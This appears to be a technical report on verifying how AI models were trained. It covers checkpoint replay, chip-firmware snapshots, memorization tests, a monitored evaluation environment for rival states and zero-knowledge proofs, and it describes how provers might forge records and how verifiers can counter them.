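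In their protocol, the prover records the weights at regular intervals, which examples went into each batch, hashes of those examples, and the training settings. The verifier first applies a statistical test of whether the starting weights look random. With ordinary training, the weights of one of their image classifiers failed this test after about seven steps on average, and those of the other failed after a single step.

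The researchers also measured the drift between repeated runs as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, the drift was about 0.001 after one step but 0.955 after 200 epochs, nearly the distance between unrelated models. With a checkpoint every epoch (390 steps), the drift between consecutive checkpoints stayed well below that level.

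Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as honest training, partly because it is hard to work backwards from the final weights. According to Nguyen and colleagues, later research contradicted this by showing that an adversary could construct records that pass the check with less computation than honest training. Choi and colleagues trace several of these forgeries to the prover's freedom to choose the starting weights, the data or its order. Starting weights can give a forger an advantage even if they pass a statistical test for randomness.

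Exact recomputation still shows whether a segment is correct, so these findings do not invalidate replay. However, they show that a set of plausible segments is weak evidence about a model's history unless the verifier also restricts how the prover may set up the run.

### Shavit's scheme

A regulator faces a harder problem than a court deciding who owns a stolen model. The thief has only the final weights and wants to avoid the cost of training, whereas a developer that breaks a rule knows its model's true training history and, as Shavit points out, may be willing to spend more than the original training cost on fabricating a false history. He calls the stricter requirement "proof of training transcript" and leaves finding a provably secure method to later research.

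His own scheme connects the transcript to the chips that did the work. At random moments, the firmware (the low-level software built into a chip) briefly halts the chip and copies the weights in its memory to storage. It then hashes the copy and either stores the hash where the prover cannot change it or sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The moments are random because a prover who could predict them could load false weights just before each copy.

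A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot contains only part of the weights. An inspector later reads the hashes from a random sample of chips. For each hash, the prover must provide the stored weights and a transcript of a run that leads to them. The verifier checks the transcript by replaying some of its segments. This prevents the prover from presenting an arbitrary self-consistent history, because the history must include weights that were on the chips when the snapshots were taken.

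The chips do not need to take snapshots often. If a chip takes one every ten days on average, its chance of recording at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95 percent. Shavit also applied his inspection formula to a single prover with 100,000 H100s, assuming that a forbidden run uses at least twice the permitted compute. For a limit of about 10^25 FLOP, the same 90 percent chance of detection requires 771 chip inspections a year. For a limit of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, it requires only 60, because a larger run occupies a larger share of the chips.

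The scheme depends on firmware that the prover cannot replace, and on inspectors being able to detect tampering. It is also hard to apply to chips that do other work, such as climate modelling, because the firmware cannot easily determine whether to take a snapshot. Shavit accepts that some chips would have to be exempt until someone solves this problem. However, the prover has to commit to its transcript without knowing every test the verifier will apply. Shavit suggests that verifiers keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

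### Testing every segment for the declared data

Choi and colleagues set out to supply cheap tests that would work on every segment, so that the verifier could reserve replay for suspicious ones. They use the fact that a language model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it. They measure this effect, which they call memorization, by comparing the loss on a training example d with the average loss on held-out data, meaning examples that the prover kept out of training:

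M(d, W) = average held-out loss at W − loss on d at W

W stands for the weights at a given checkpoint. If the prover used the declared data in a segment, M should rise more across that segment than across others. The verifier only has to run examples through the saved models, which takes much less compute than training.

The main experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments. They tested 1 percent of the data in each segment and estimated that their new tests took 1.3 percent of the training compute. Replaying even one segment would have taken 5.6 percent. The same pattern appeared in the Pythia family of language models, where it was clearer in the model with 1 billion weights than in the one with 70 million. The pattern seemed to weaken towards the end of training, when the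 learning rate is low.

The tests detected several kinds of false record. When Choi and colleagues joined two runs, the weights jumped at the join, and the models after it showed no sign of having trained on the data declared before it. Checkpoints they constructed without training failed the memorization test, even when the loss curve looked normal. The method also consistently distinguished honest segments from those that left out part of the declared data, even when that part was only 5 percent.

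Secretly added data is harder to find, because the verifier cannot test the model on examples it does not have. In one experiment, the researchers added 50 percent more text of the same kind to a single segment. In another, they added 5 percent more data in the form of computer code from GitHub. The memorization test showed nothing unusual in either case, but the weight change spiked, and replaying the segment confirmed the violation. A verifier could miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, so the method cannot reliably detect a small set of copyrighted texts or a deliberately inserted backdoor. Choi and colleagues also warn that a prover might hide a large weight change by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reported.

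To stop a prover from choosing convenient starting weights or a convenient data order, they calculate the random seed from the data:

s = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r )

Here d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, H is a hash function and r is a random number that lets the prover run the same data more than once. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing a single character in one example changes both. A prover that already has a model can no longer adjust a false dataset step by step until it leads to that model. The verifier can recalculate the seed from the hashes of the examples alone.

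This defence requires the data to exist before training starts. It can work in stages if the data arrives in large batches, but Choi and colleagues say it does not cover reinforcement learning. Shavit found the same gap in his advance commitments. A verifier could still replay a reinforcement-learning update from recorded answers and scores, but would not have the defence's assurance that nobody had designed the data to produce a particular result.

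Later experiments support using tests that need little compute to guide replay, but not to replace it. Nguyen and colleagues trained small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights and compared statistics about their gradients with those from a reference run by the verifier. Across 2,700 runs, the statistics helped expose strong tampering with the gradients. But when a prover fabricated a run and supplied statistics from genuine training, none of the statistical detectors they tried could distinguish it from an honest run, while replaying random segments could. The combined system still rejected up to 4.4 percent of honest runs, which is a worrying rate if a rejection could lead to an accusation against a state.

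For larger models, the evidence comes from fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and in a random audit their prototype detected a false report about the size of an update. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only small added matrices, which makes checkpoints much smaller than in full training. Replaying the pre-training of a model on thousands of chips remains a much larger problem.

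### What replay costs each side

The prover's main burdens are storing checkpoints and, if the two sides require an exact match, training deterministically. In a common setup, a full checkpoint contains the weights and the Adam optimizer's two running averages, all stored as 32-bit numbers, for a total of 12 bytes per weight. A checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights is therefore about 4.9 terabytes, and 10,000 of them would take about 49 petabytes.

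The prover could store less if the verifier drew segments during training. In Nguyen and colleagues' system, the prover commits to the checkpoints of one epoch, learns which segments the verifier has drawn, and deletes the others. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17, but nobody can later check a deleted segment that has become suspicious. If the two sides agree on the total number of draws in advance, a prover that has seen all of them also knows that the rest of the run will go unchecked.

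Saving fewer checkpoints also reduces storage, but it makes each replay longer. To check a single step, a verifier has to start from the last checkpoint before it. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, that means recomputing 50.5 steps on average. To combine sparse checkpoints with short replays, Choi and colleagues suggest that the prover rerun a chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints at closer intervals. The verifier would then test a few of the shorter pieces, and the process could repeat until a piece was short enough for the verifier to replay with little compute.

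The verifier needs computing time and suitable machines. A check that uses 4.6 percent of the training compute would take a cluster with one-twentieth of the prover's chips almost as long as the original run, if the cluster worked equally efficiently. The cluster has to be large enough to hold the model and its optimizer state, even if it checks only a few segments. It also needs hardware that gives results comparable to the prover's, and Choi and colleagues note that a verifier may be unable to obtain this if the prover uses specialized or proprietary machines. Whoever runs the cluster would also handle the prover's secrets, so where it is and who controls it matter as much as its size.

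### What a match proves

If a replay reproduces the committed weights exactly, the verifier knows that the declared code, applied to the declared data and the committed starting checkpoint, produces the committed end checkpoint. If the weights only have to match within a tolerance, the check shows only that the end checkpoint is plausible, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains.

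Neither result shows where the starting checkpoint came from. To establish that, the verifier needs evidence about the earlier segments, back to starting weights that the prover could not choose. Choi and colleagues therefore require a training record to be both faithful and unique. A record is faithful if the declared training leads to the declared checkpoints. It is unique if the prover could not find a different dataset that would lead to the same model through an equally valid record. Replay tests faithfulness, but uniqueness depends on other rules, such as deriving the seed from the data.

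A match also doesn't show when or where the original computation took place, which is why Shavit adds snapshots from the chips. It doesn't show that the data was harmless either. If the prover declares a dataset that contains a backdoor and trains on it as declared, every segment will pass, so the verifier has to examine the data separately.

The most troublesome case is declared code that does not really train the model. Baker and colleagues describe a prover that first produces a model in secret, then submits "training" code that copies precomputed weights out of the supposed data. Sampling more often would not help, because the verifier would be running the same deceptive program and every replay would match, even bit for bit.

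The verifier therefore has to check that the code has the structure of ordinary training. Baker and colleagues propose dividing it into separate functions for the forward pass and loss, the backward pass, and the update. The update must have the form

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + u(g₁, …, gₜ)

where gₜ is the gradient at step t and u is a simple rule, for instance one that takes fewer than 10,000 characters of Python. The verifier runs each function in isolation, so that the update rule cannot read hidden weights from the data. It can also calculate the gradients with its own backward-pass program and compare the results. The prover may have to supply this divided version alongside the faster code that it actually used, and the verifier would check that the two give sufficiently similar results.

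After these checks, the forward pass and the data are the main places left to hide deception. A verifier could have another AI model inspect both, compare the data's statistics with those of ordinary text, or ask where a sample of the data came from. Random starting weights, a random data order and memorization tests may also expose deceptive code, although Choi and colleagues did not design them for that purpose. Baker and colleagues think the problem is easier than the general search for backdoors in software, because the verifier only has to know how the code behaves on the declared inputs. They acknowledge that the available tests are heuristics and that someone may find new ways around them.

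A prover could also overstate its compute by declaring code that contains unnecessary calculations, skipping them in the real run and using the saved chip-hours for undeclared training. The declared weights would still match, because the extra calculations don't affect them. Baker and colleagues suggest using a compiler and an AI model to search for unused operations, and checking whether the trained model performs as well as expected for its declared compute. They consider this form of cheating harder to counter than the other ways of overstating compute they discuss, such as declaring the same work twice.

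## Replaying a secret training run without exposing it

Replaying a training run requires the weights, the training data and the code, which no state will hand to a rival. A rival verifying the run also has no reason to trust a computer the prover controls. The replay therefore has to run on a machine that the verifier trusts to report the result correctly and that lets the prover limit what information leaves it.

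### Whose machine does the replay

If the verifier built and runs the machine, a match shows that the declared code leads from one committed checkpoint to the next. The verifier can also examine the code and data for itself. If the prover runs the machine, a reported match proves very little, because the prover already has the committed end checkpoint and its machine can copy that checkpoint instead of computing it.

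Hiding the expected result makes cheating harder. The verifier can give an untrusted machine only the inputs, then use its own small computer to compare the output with the commitment. If the untrusted machine has no link to the prover's records, it can't copy the expected result. But a machine that the prover designed could still apply a secret rule from the original run and produce the same false result. The verifier therefore needs at least one replay on hardware that the prover did not design.

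The parties could put that hardware in several places. If it is at the verifier's site, the verifier gets the best evidence, but the prover gets the least protection because it cannot see what happens to its files after they arrive.

One compromise is a data centre that both sides trust. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes a "mutually verified data center" for privacy-preserving computations, combined with narrow-purpose verification hardware in the data centres under inspection. It says this is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. The two sides would have only one evaluation site to guard, but the prover's secrets would have to travel there, and both sides would have to trust what the machines did with them.

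If the isolated environment is inside the prover's own data centre, the secrets never leave the building, even in encrypted form. However, every monitored data centre then needs its own environment, and each one is another place where secrets could leak. The verifier also has to rely on equipment in its rival's building.

### A draft design for rival states

The most detailed plan for an environment of this kind is *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Cankaya assumes that each side is a government working with all its domestic companies and has some of the best hackers in the world. He has revised the draft once and invites experts to point out its errors.

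The design does not require any digital chip that both sides trust. Each side trusts only its own computers, and the parts that both must trust are simple enough to inspect. The system collects evidence continuously but examines only a small sample of it later:

1. The parties enclose a group of servers so that data can enter and leave only through monitored optical cables. A splitter on each cable sends a copy of the traffic to a network tap.
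2. The tap divides the traffic into groups of packets, hashes each group and signs the hash. It cannot tell whether a group contains part of a checkpoint, a user's question or a software update.
3. The signed hashes leave the building, and both sides store them. The prover recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else.
4. The prover keeps the plaintext, meaning the readable traffic, or whatever it needs to regenerate that traffic exactly. It also writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which file or calculation.
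5. The verifier later chooses a random subset of the hashes and sends its choice to the secure evaluation environment, an isolated group of computers in the prover's data centre.
6. The prover gives the environment the plaintext for those hashes, the relevant part of the manifest and the technical details needed to repeat the calculation.
7. Computers belonging to the different parties separately check the plaintext against the hashes, reassemble the files and repeat the calculation.
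8. The computers check whether the work complied with the agreement, and then compare their verdicts.
9. If the verdicts agree, an answer in a format fixed in advance leaves the environment. For a clean audit, it may contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about.

The verifier can make its choice at any time while the prover still has the records. It can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheating prover would have to anticipate future tests as well as current ones.

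An audit can also end without a clear answer. If the prover cannot produce plaintext that matches a hash, it fails the challenge. If the recalculation gives a different result, the prover may have described the work falsely, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the parties' computers give conflicting results, nothing leaves the environment and an investigation begins.

If n sampled checks all come back clean, the sampling formula for replay gives 95 percent confidence that at most about 3/n of the recorded work broke the rules. *If you can't trust, then verify*, an essay that explains the design in simpler terms, gives the example of 300 clean checks, which show with the same confidence that less than 1 percent of the traffic is false. After 10,000 clean checks, the limit is 0.03 percent. This is reassuring for millions of separate user requests, but less so for a training run, where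 a single false segment can hide a long undeclared history.

### Splitters, one-way links and duplicate computers

The simplest passive optical splitter is made of glass fibres fused together so that the light in one continues into two. It contains no electronics or software, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. With a splitter on the cable, both sides receive the same signal, so neither has to rely on the other for a copy.

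The verifier's questions enter the environment through a one-way link called a data diode. The link has a laser only at the sending end and a light sensor only at the receiving end. An optical isolator between them blocks light travelling backwards. The prover also monitors the link through splitters and can raise an alarm if a signal travels the wrong way.

Outgoing answers need more care, because the verifier's device could hide information in the exact timing or colour of its light pulses. The prover therefore converts the light into an electrical signal and resends it with its own laser, in batches or at random moments. This removes the hidden signals but gives the prover a chance to alter the message. To prevent that, another splitter returns a copy of the forwarded message to the verifier's device, which compares it with the original.

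Cankaya recommends placing at least three small clusters inside the environment: one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They should have different suppliers, hardware and software, so that a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all. All three receive the same inputs, and nothing leaves the environment unless their outputs match. This lets the verifier's cluster block a false "pass" and the prover's cluster block a message that contains secrets.

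Even a trusted domestic supplier may be unable to secure a whole AI server against attack. Cankaya therefore proposes that each party pair a very simple computer, the instructor, with a fast commercial machine, the executor. The instructor gives the executor the inputs but withholds the expected result, then compares the executor's output with that result itself. Engineers may be able to prove mathematically that the instructor's few functions are correct, which isn't feasible for a modern AI chip and its software.

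This only works if computers of different makes reach the same numbers. In Cankaya's solution, the prover records the chip model, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and the number of inputs in each batch, so that other hardware can imitate the original order of additions. He has demonstrated this for a language model with 4 billion weights, but only when the finished model was producing text. His program was a proof of concept that he did not optimise for speed.

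### The cost of the equipment

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. These targets cover only equipment, so any slowdown from deterministic training would add to the expense.

His estimate for the taps assumes that the data crossing the boundary is at most 100 times the traffic expected between the models and their users when the hardware is fully used. He leaves open what mix of traffic actually enters and leaves AI data centres.

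The evaluation environment could be as small as three server racks, but it would then replay a large training run slowly. For a run of 10 million GPU-hours, replaying 459 of 10,000 segments takes about 459,000 GPU-hours. If each party had 72 equally fast chips with enough memory, each would need about 266 days. Dividing the run into a million segments would cut this to less than three days, but the prover would have to store or regenerate a hundred times as many checkpoints.

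### Why training is harder to monitor than use

Cankaya designed the system mainly for inference, the use of a finished model. A few hundred chips can answer users' questions on their own, and the data crossing their boundary is mostly text and other small files. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange gradients, so a boundary around a few hundred of them would cut through some of the busiest connections in the data centre.

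The parties could instead draw the boundary around the entire training cluster. The taps would then capture data entering and leaving the cluster, but not the exchanges between chips. If the prover stored its checkpoints outside the boundary, each one would pass a tap on the way to storage, and the verifier would have a hash from the time of the run. The hash would supply some of the evidence that replay lacks, because a matching segment alone does not show when or where the original calculation took place.

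The alternative is to tap the internal networks that carry gradients and checkpoints. These networks carry so much data that Cankaya thinks the taps would probably have to sample the optical links at random. Gradients are also of little use to a verifier without a manifest that connects them to the training data.

*If you can't trust, then verify* suggests a further difficulty, which is that an audit might have to take over the entire data centre. A user's question and the model's answer are small and self-contained, but a training segment may occupy the whole facility from one checkpoint to the next. Using the whole facility would be the quickest way to replay the segment, though a smaller cluster could do it more slowly if it had enough memory and reproduced the original order of additions.

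The essay also speculates that newer training methods could make audits easier. In these methods, separate "islands" of chips train on their own portions of the data and only occasionally combine their results. A verifier could then replay one island's work instead of the whole cluster's. This would help only with runs that use such methods, and each island's calculations would still have to be reproducible.

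### What engineers have built and tested

Nobody has yet demonstrated the complete system, though several groups are working on parts of it. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is developing recomputation for data centres. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*, Amodo's technique repeats portions of an AI workload and compares the outputs, so that outside auditors can confirm that a data centre is running an approved model, not training a new one. This is a narrower task than confirming how a model was trained. According to the article, the method also cannot find training in hidden data centres and depends on the inspected party's cooperation.

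Amodo has also compared the signal strength, reliability and delay of different ways to tap data-centre networks. It is now studying whether passive splitters work on links that carry 53 to 112 billion signal pulses a second. The results will help determine whether anyone can tap the internal networks quickly and affordably, which matters especially for training.

Amodo is also working on memory tests. A prover that secretly trains a second model has to store that model's weights somewhere, so the verifier could fill a machine's memory with random data and then ask for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machine had kept room for something else, it would have to fetch some of those pieces from elsewhere, and the answers would arrive late. Local memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, compared with one or two microseconds for memory in another server. Cankaya estimates that filling the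 working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and their solid-state drives hours. Amodo's experiments are at an early stage, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing test over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) is the organisers' summary of the workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development, which the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted on 17 May 2026. It reports that Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype for recomputing a model's outputs despite the usual sources of variation. These include the order of additions and the routing in models that send each token through only some parts of the network. The summary gives no figures for the prototype's speed or accuracy.

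Anjay Friedman of RAND, a policy research organisation, led a discussion on logging a model's inputs and outputs securely and completely for later sampling. His colleague Mauricio Baker outlined how memory tests could reduce the need to install new equipment. Most of the recomputation work at the workshop concerned inference, and the summary lists evidence about training as a direction for future research. Many of the methods are not ready for use at scale, according to the summary.

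Some components have precedents. Stock exchanges already tap their networks to record trades, and Frankfurt's exchange used 60 devices for this. In nuclear arms control, researchers built computers that analyse secret measurements of a warhead and show inspectors only a yes or no. Another group built a small device that repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic and holds back any output it cannot confirm. The device needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code, but its guarantee depends on everyone trusting it, and rival states would not.

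### What the inspectors have to do

The design relies partly on trusting inspectors instead of chips. They must check that every tap is on the right cable, that no unmonitored cable leaves the enclosure, and that nobody has swapped a device. Scher and Thiergart note that physical inspections could begin immediately, but only if the prover allows access to its data centres.

Guards or sensors continuously watch the outer perimeter, the cabling of the taps, and everyone who enters the building or handles equipment. Other sensors constantly monitor the servers for suspicious radio or sound signals, and can send the verifier only an alarm.

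Inspectors also examine random samples of splitters, one-way links, sensors and seals. Cankaya wants these parts to be easy to replace, so that an inspector can pick one without warning and send it for laboratory tests that may destroy it. But he thinks a foreign chip should still be treated as untrusted after inspectors have examined it.

Inspectors may learn secrets while doing this work. The prover can require teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another, although this gives little protection if several members work for the same intelligence service. The division of labour helps more, because inspectors handle cables and enclosures while only the isolated computers handle weights and training data.

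Inspectors have worked at sensitive sites before. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did similar work in Utah. Those inspectors checked large objects at a gate, but the inspectors in Cankaya's design would need access to cables inside a working data centre. He has not yet worked out how to install the taps securely or power them.

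### Leaks through the evaluation environment

The verifier's cluster in the evaluation environment is the greatest danger to the prover because it handles the actual weights and data. Splitters and cross-checks control its official output, but it could also leak information through radio waves, sound or the power supply.

Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, copying the 810 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3.1 would take about 205 years, but a 1,000-character description of a training method would take eight seconds. Because even a few bits may matter here, he wants much stricter protection for the evaluation environment than for the rest of the data centre, which is more practical because the environment is small.

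Even with perfect shielding, a cluster can leak information through deliberate faults. Suppose the verifier's cluster is set up to reveal whether the prover uses a certain training method. If the prover does, the cluster gives a wrong verdict. The other clusters disagree, so no message leaves the environment, and the verifier outside learns the answer from the missing message. Cankaya counts this as one bit per event and proposes that the parties agree on a maximum rate of faults, above which they investigate.

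The limit would have to be strict, because the choice of which audits to spoil also carries information. With N audits and k faults, there are C(N, k) possible patterns, which can encode log₂ C(N, k) bits. Ten faults in 10,000 audits could therefore reveal about 111 bits, which is far too few to copy the weights but almost the length of a common 128-bit encryption key.

The agreed answer can leak information too. If the verifier could run any program, it could ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the prover's methods, and the clusters would all return the same true answers. Both sides therefore need to approve each program, and the instructor can check for both signatures before running it. Before signing, the prover has to understand the program well enough to see what its answers might reveal.

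### Tampering with the equipment

The prover owns the building and can practise attacks on an exact copy of the equipment before using them on the real system. It might replace a tap, corrupt a supplier, or interfere with the construction of the evaluation environment. Inspecting the finished installation may not reveal a change made in a factory.

Cankaya replies that disabling the equipment would not be enough, because the verifier would notice if the tap stopped sending hashes. The prover would have to make the tap send false hashes that matched its own records and survived later audits. Exploiting a compromised device on the verifier's side would be similarly difficult, because the prover recalculates every hash the device sends.

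He also assumes that both sides want to keep any cheating secret. Such a party should hold back if

p × C > G

where p is the chance of detection, C is the cost of getting caught and G is the gain from cheating. For a single false segment in 10,000, 459 random checks give a detection chance of about 4.6 percent, so the penalty would have to be about 22 times the gain. Extra layers of detection raise p. But a state that believed one secret run would give it a decisive advantage might put G so high that no realistic penalty would deter it.

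### False alarms

Deterrence also depends on knowing why a check failed. A mismatch could come from cheating, a hardware fault or faulty audit software. As with any replay, the verifier can neither excuse every mismatch nor treat each one as a violation.

Audits that require judgement make the problem worse. Cankaya would let AI models search the evidence for forbidden uses or training data, but such models make mistakes, and text hidden in the records may manipulate them. If the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 honest records, 10,000 audits a day would produce ten false alarms. The parties can reduce this problem by using exact tests where possible, such as checking whether a model's hash is on an approved list.

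Even exact tests need a procedure for handling mismatches. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system beforehand to learn which errors are common, and to agree on steps that reveal progressively more information until they can attribute a mismatch to a fault or to cheating. *If you can't trust, then verify* suggests that a neutral third party's computer could first examine the case inside the environment, or that a team of people could come to analyse the data. Cankaya's draft omits the details of an investigation because they are partly political. A treaty would have to settle them soon, since even an honest training run the size of Llama 3.1 may contain hundreds of hardware faults.

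## Zero-knowledge proofs of a whole training run

With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover's records would not have to be read on a rival's machines in an isolated environment. The prover generates the proof on its own computers and sends it to the verifier as a short file, but this takes far more computation than the training itself.

Most current systems aim to produce zk-SNARKs, which are short proofs that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover. Shortness and secrecy are separate properties, and a developer with secret weights needs both. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that people in the cryptocurrency industry often say "ZK" when they only mean that a proof is short.

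### From a program to a list of equations

A proof system restates the computation as equations between whole numbers. Most systems use a finite field, which consists of the numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. If a result reaches p or more, only its remainder after division by p counts. With p = 101, 12 × 22 = 62, because 264 leaves a remainder of 62. This arithmetic never rounds, so the order of additions doesn't change the sum. Real systems use much larger primes, such as one just below 2⁶⁴.

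A calculation such as y = wx + b becomes two equations, m = w × x and y = m + b. The prover claims to know numbers that satisfy every equation, and claims that the weights among them match its published commitment.

Language models also use exponentials and square roots, which would take many additions and multiplications to express. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) handles these functions partly with public tables. The prover shows that each input-output pair appears in the corresponding table.

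With batches of 16 million tokens, one training step for a model the size of Llama 3.1 takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. A verifier who checked the equations one by one would have to redo the whole computation, so the proof has to test enormous numbers of them at once.

### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work in a language model, and a test devised by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds shows why checking it can be cheap. Take these matrices, with a semicolon between the rows:

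A = [1, 2; 3, 4]

B = [5, 6; 7, 8]

C = [19, 22; 43, 50]

To check that C = AB, the verifier picks a random list of numbers r, say (2, 5), and multiplies both sides by it:

Br = (40, 54)

A(Br) = (148, 336) = (47, 33) in the field with p = 101

Cr = (148, 336) = (47, 33)

If the prover had written 51 instead of 50 in C, the last line would have given (47, 38). The false matrix would pass only if the second number in r were 0, which has a 1 in 101 chance. With a prime near 2⁶⁴, the chance is about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁹.

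Multiplying two n × n matrices the usual way takes n³ multiplications, and the test takes 3n². If n is 10,000, the test needs about 3,300 times fewer.

Freivalds' test requires the verifier to see all three matrices. A method called sum-check avoids this by turning each matrix into a formula. For the matrices above, the formulas are

A(x, k) = 1 + 2x + k

B(k, y) = 5 + 2k + y

C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy

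Setting the variables to 0 or 1 picks out an entry. C(1, 0), for example, is 43, the entry in the second row and first column. The rule for matrix multiplication becomes

C(x, y) = A(x, 0) B(0, y) + A(x, 1) B(1, y)

and it holds for every x and y in the field, not only for 0 and 1. The prover commits to the three formulas, and the check proceeds as follows:

1. The verifier picks a random point, say x = 2 and y = 3. The prover opens C(2, 3) = 100.
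2. The prover sends the formula g(k) = A(2, k) B(k, 3) = (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k².
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
4. The verifier picks a random k, say 7, and calculates g(7) = 264 = 62.
5. The prover opens A(2, 7) = 12 and B(7, 3) = 22. The verifier confirms that 12 × 22 = 62.

With 51 instead of 50, C(2, 3) would be 106, which equals 5 in this field. To pass step 3, the prover would have to send a different quadratic whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. Two different quadratics agree for at most two values of k, so the false quadratic would pass step 5 with probability at most 2 in 101. The true and false versions of C have a similarly small chance of agreeing at the verifier's first random point. A large prime makes both chances negligible.

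The openings require a polynomial commitment, which lets the prover reveal a polynomial's value at any point and prove that it is correct, whereas a Merkle root only lets the prover open the stored entries.

Larger matrices need more rounds. The verifier needs one more each time the number of terms in a sum doubles, so sums of 4,096 terms take 12 rounds. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the checks start at the model's output and work backwards. Each check leaves a claim about a layer's weights, which the verifier checks against the commitment, and a claim about the layer's input, which is the output of the previous layer.

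Two changes turn this exchange into a zk-SNARK. The opened values, such as 12 and 22, would reveal something about the matrices, so the prover mixes in random numbers that hide them without affecting the checks. The prover also replaces the verifier's random choices with hashes of everything it has sent so far. A cheating prover can't control the hashes, but it can try many times in private until it gets ones that let a false proof pass. The chance of cheating successfully must therefore stay tiny even after a huge number of attempts. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for checking commercial AI services, allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and aims for a total chance of success below one in a trillion.

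### Folding many steps into one proof

A training run would produce one proof per step, and checking a million of them separately would take a long time. Folding combines the equations of two steps into one set. Suppose one step contains the equation a₁b₁ = c₁ and the next contains a₂b₂ = c₂. The prover first commits to the mixed term t = a₁b₂ + a₂b₁. It then receives a random number r and forms a = a₁ + r a₂ and b = b₁ + r b₂. If both equations are true, then

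ab = c₁ + r t + r² c₂

For example, 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 5 = 20 give t = 22. With r = 3, a is 14 and b is 18, so both sides equal 252. If either original equation were false, the two sides could agree for at most two values of r. The combined equation has an extra term, so folding schemes use a slightly more general form that allows for it. The prover can then fold in the remaining steps one at a time and produce a full proof only for the final result.

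The other common method is recursion. Checking a proof is a computation, so the prover can prove that it has checked two earlier proofs and found them valid. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes merging proofs of small pieces of a model this way. The size of the final proof and the time needed to check it don't depend on the size of the model.

For training, each step must also start from the weights that the previous step produced, so the equations compare the two commitments. The verifier ends up with one proof, the commitments to the first and last weights, and the number of steps between them.

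Folding and recursion shorten the final proof, but the prover still has to process every step. If the prover saved the weights between steps, it can prove the steps in parallel on different machines after training has finished, then merge the proofs in pairs.

### Why the prover pays so much more

The verifier tests a few random points, but the prover has to calculate and commit to all the intermediate results those points come from. A value that takes 8 or 16 bits during training may become a 64-bit field element. Arithmetic in a large field makes little use of the special circuits GPUs have for multiplying small numbers quickly. Lookups, range checks and the numbers that hide the secrets add more work.

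Proving can take far more work than verifying. In Liang and colleagues' measurements, for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and texts of 512 tokens, the prover takes 41 to 59 seconds and the verifier less than half a second. With recursion, the verifier's work can stay constant while the prover's grows with every step.

Some designs make proving faster but checking slower. FlashProve, which Anthropic and several partners released in November 2026, proves that a particular model produced a reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, it processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100, or one 1,024-token request about every nine seconds. Checking that request takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, which is more time per request than the prover needs, but the verifier doesn't need a GPU or a copy of the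 weights.

### Replacing fractions with whole numbers

Finite fields have no convenient equivalent of the floating-point numbers that GPUs use. Most systems therefore use fixed-point arithmetic, which multiplies every number by a fixed scale and rounds it to a whole number. With a scale of 1,000, the number 0.125 becomes 125 and 0.3337 becomes 334. Their product, 41,750, has a scale of a million, so the prover must divide it by 1,000 and round again to return to the original scale. The result, 42, stands for 0.042, while the exact product of the original numbers is 0.0417125.

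The prover also has to prove this division. It supplies the quotient 42 and the remainder −250, and shows that

41,750 = 42 × 1,000 − 250

The prover must then show that the remainder lies between −500 and 499, because otherwise it could claim any quotient. The proof needs this check wherever the model rescales a number. The prime must also be large enough that no sum wraps around. Adding 4,096 products of 16-bit numbers can give a total of about four trillion.

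Fixed-point numbers are particularly awkward for training because the updates are very small. With a scale of 65,536, the smallest step is about 0.000015. A learning rate of 0.0001 and a gradient of 0.001 give an update of 0.0000001, which rounds to zero, so the weight would not change. The prover can use a finer scale, but then it has to handle larger numbers. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists the extra computation, the memory use and the possible loss of precision among the main obstacles to proofs for language models.

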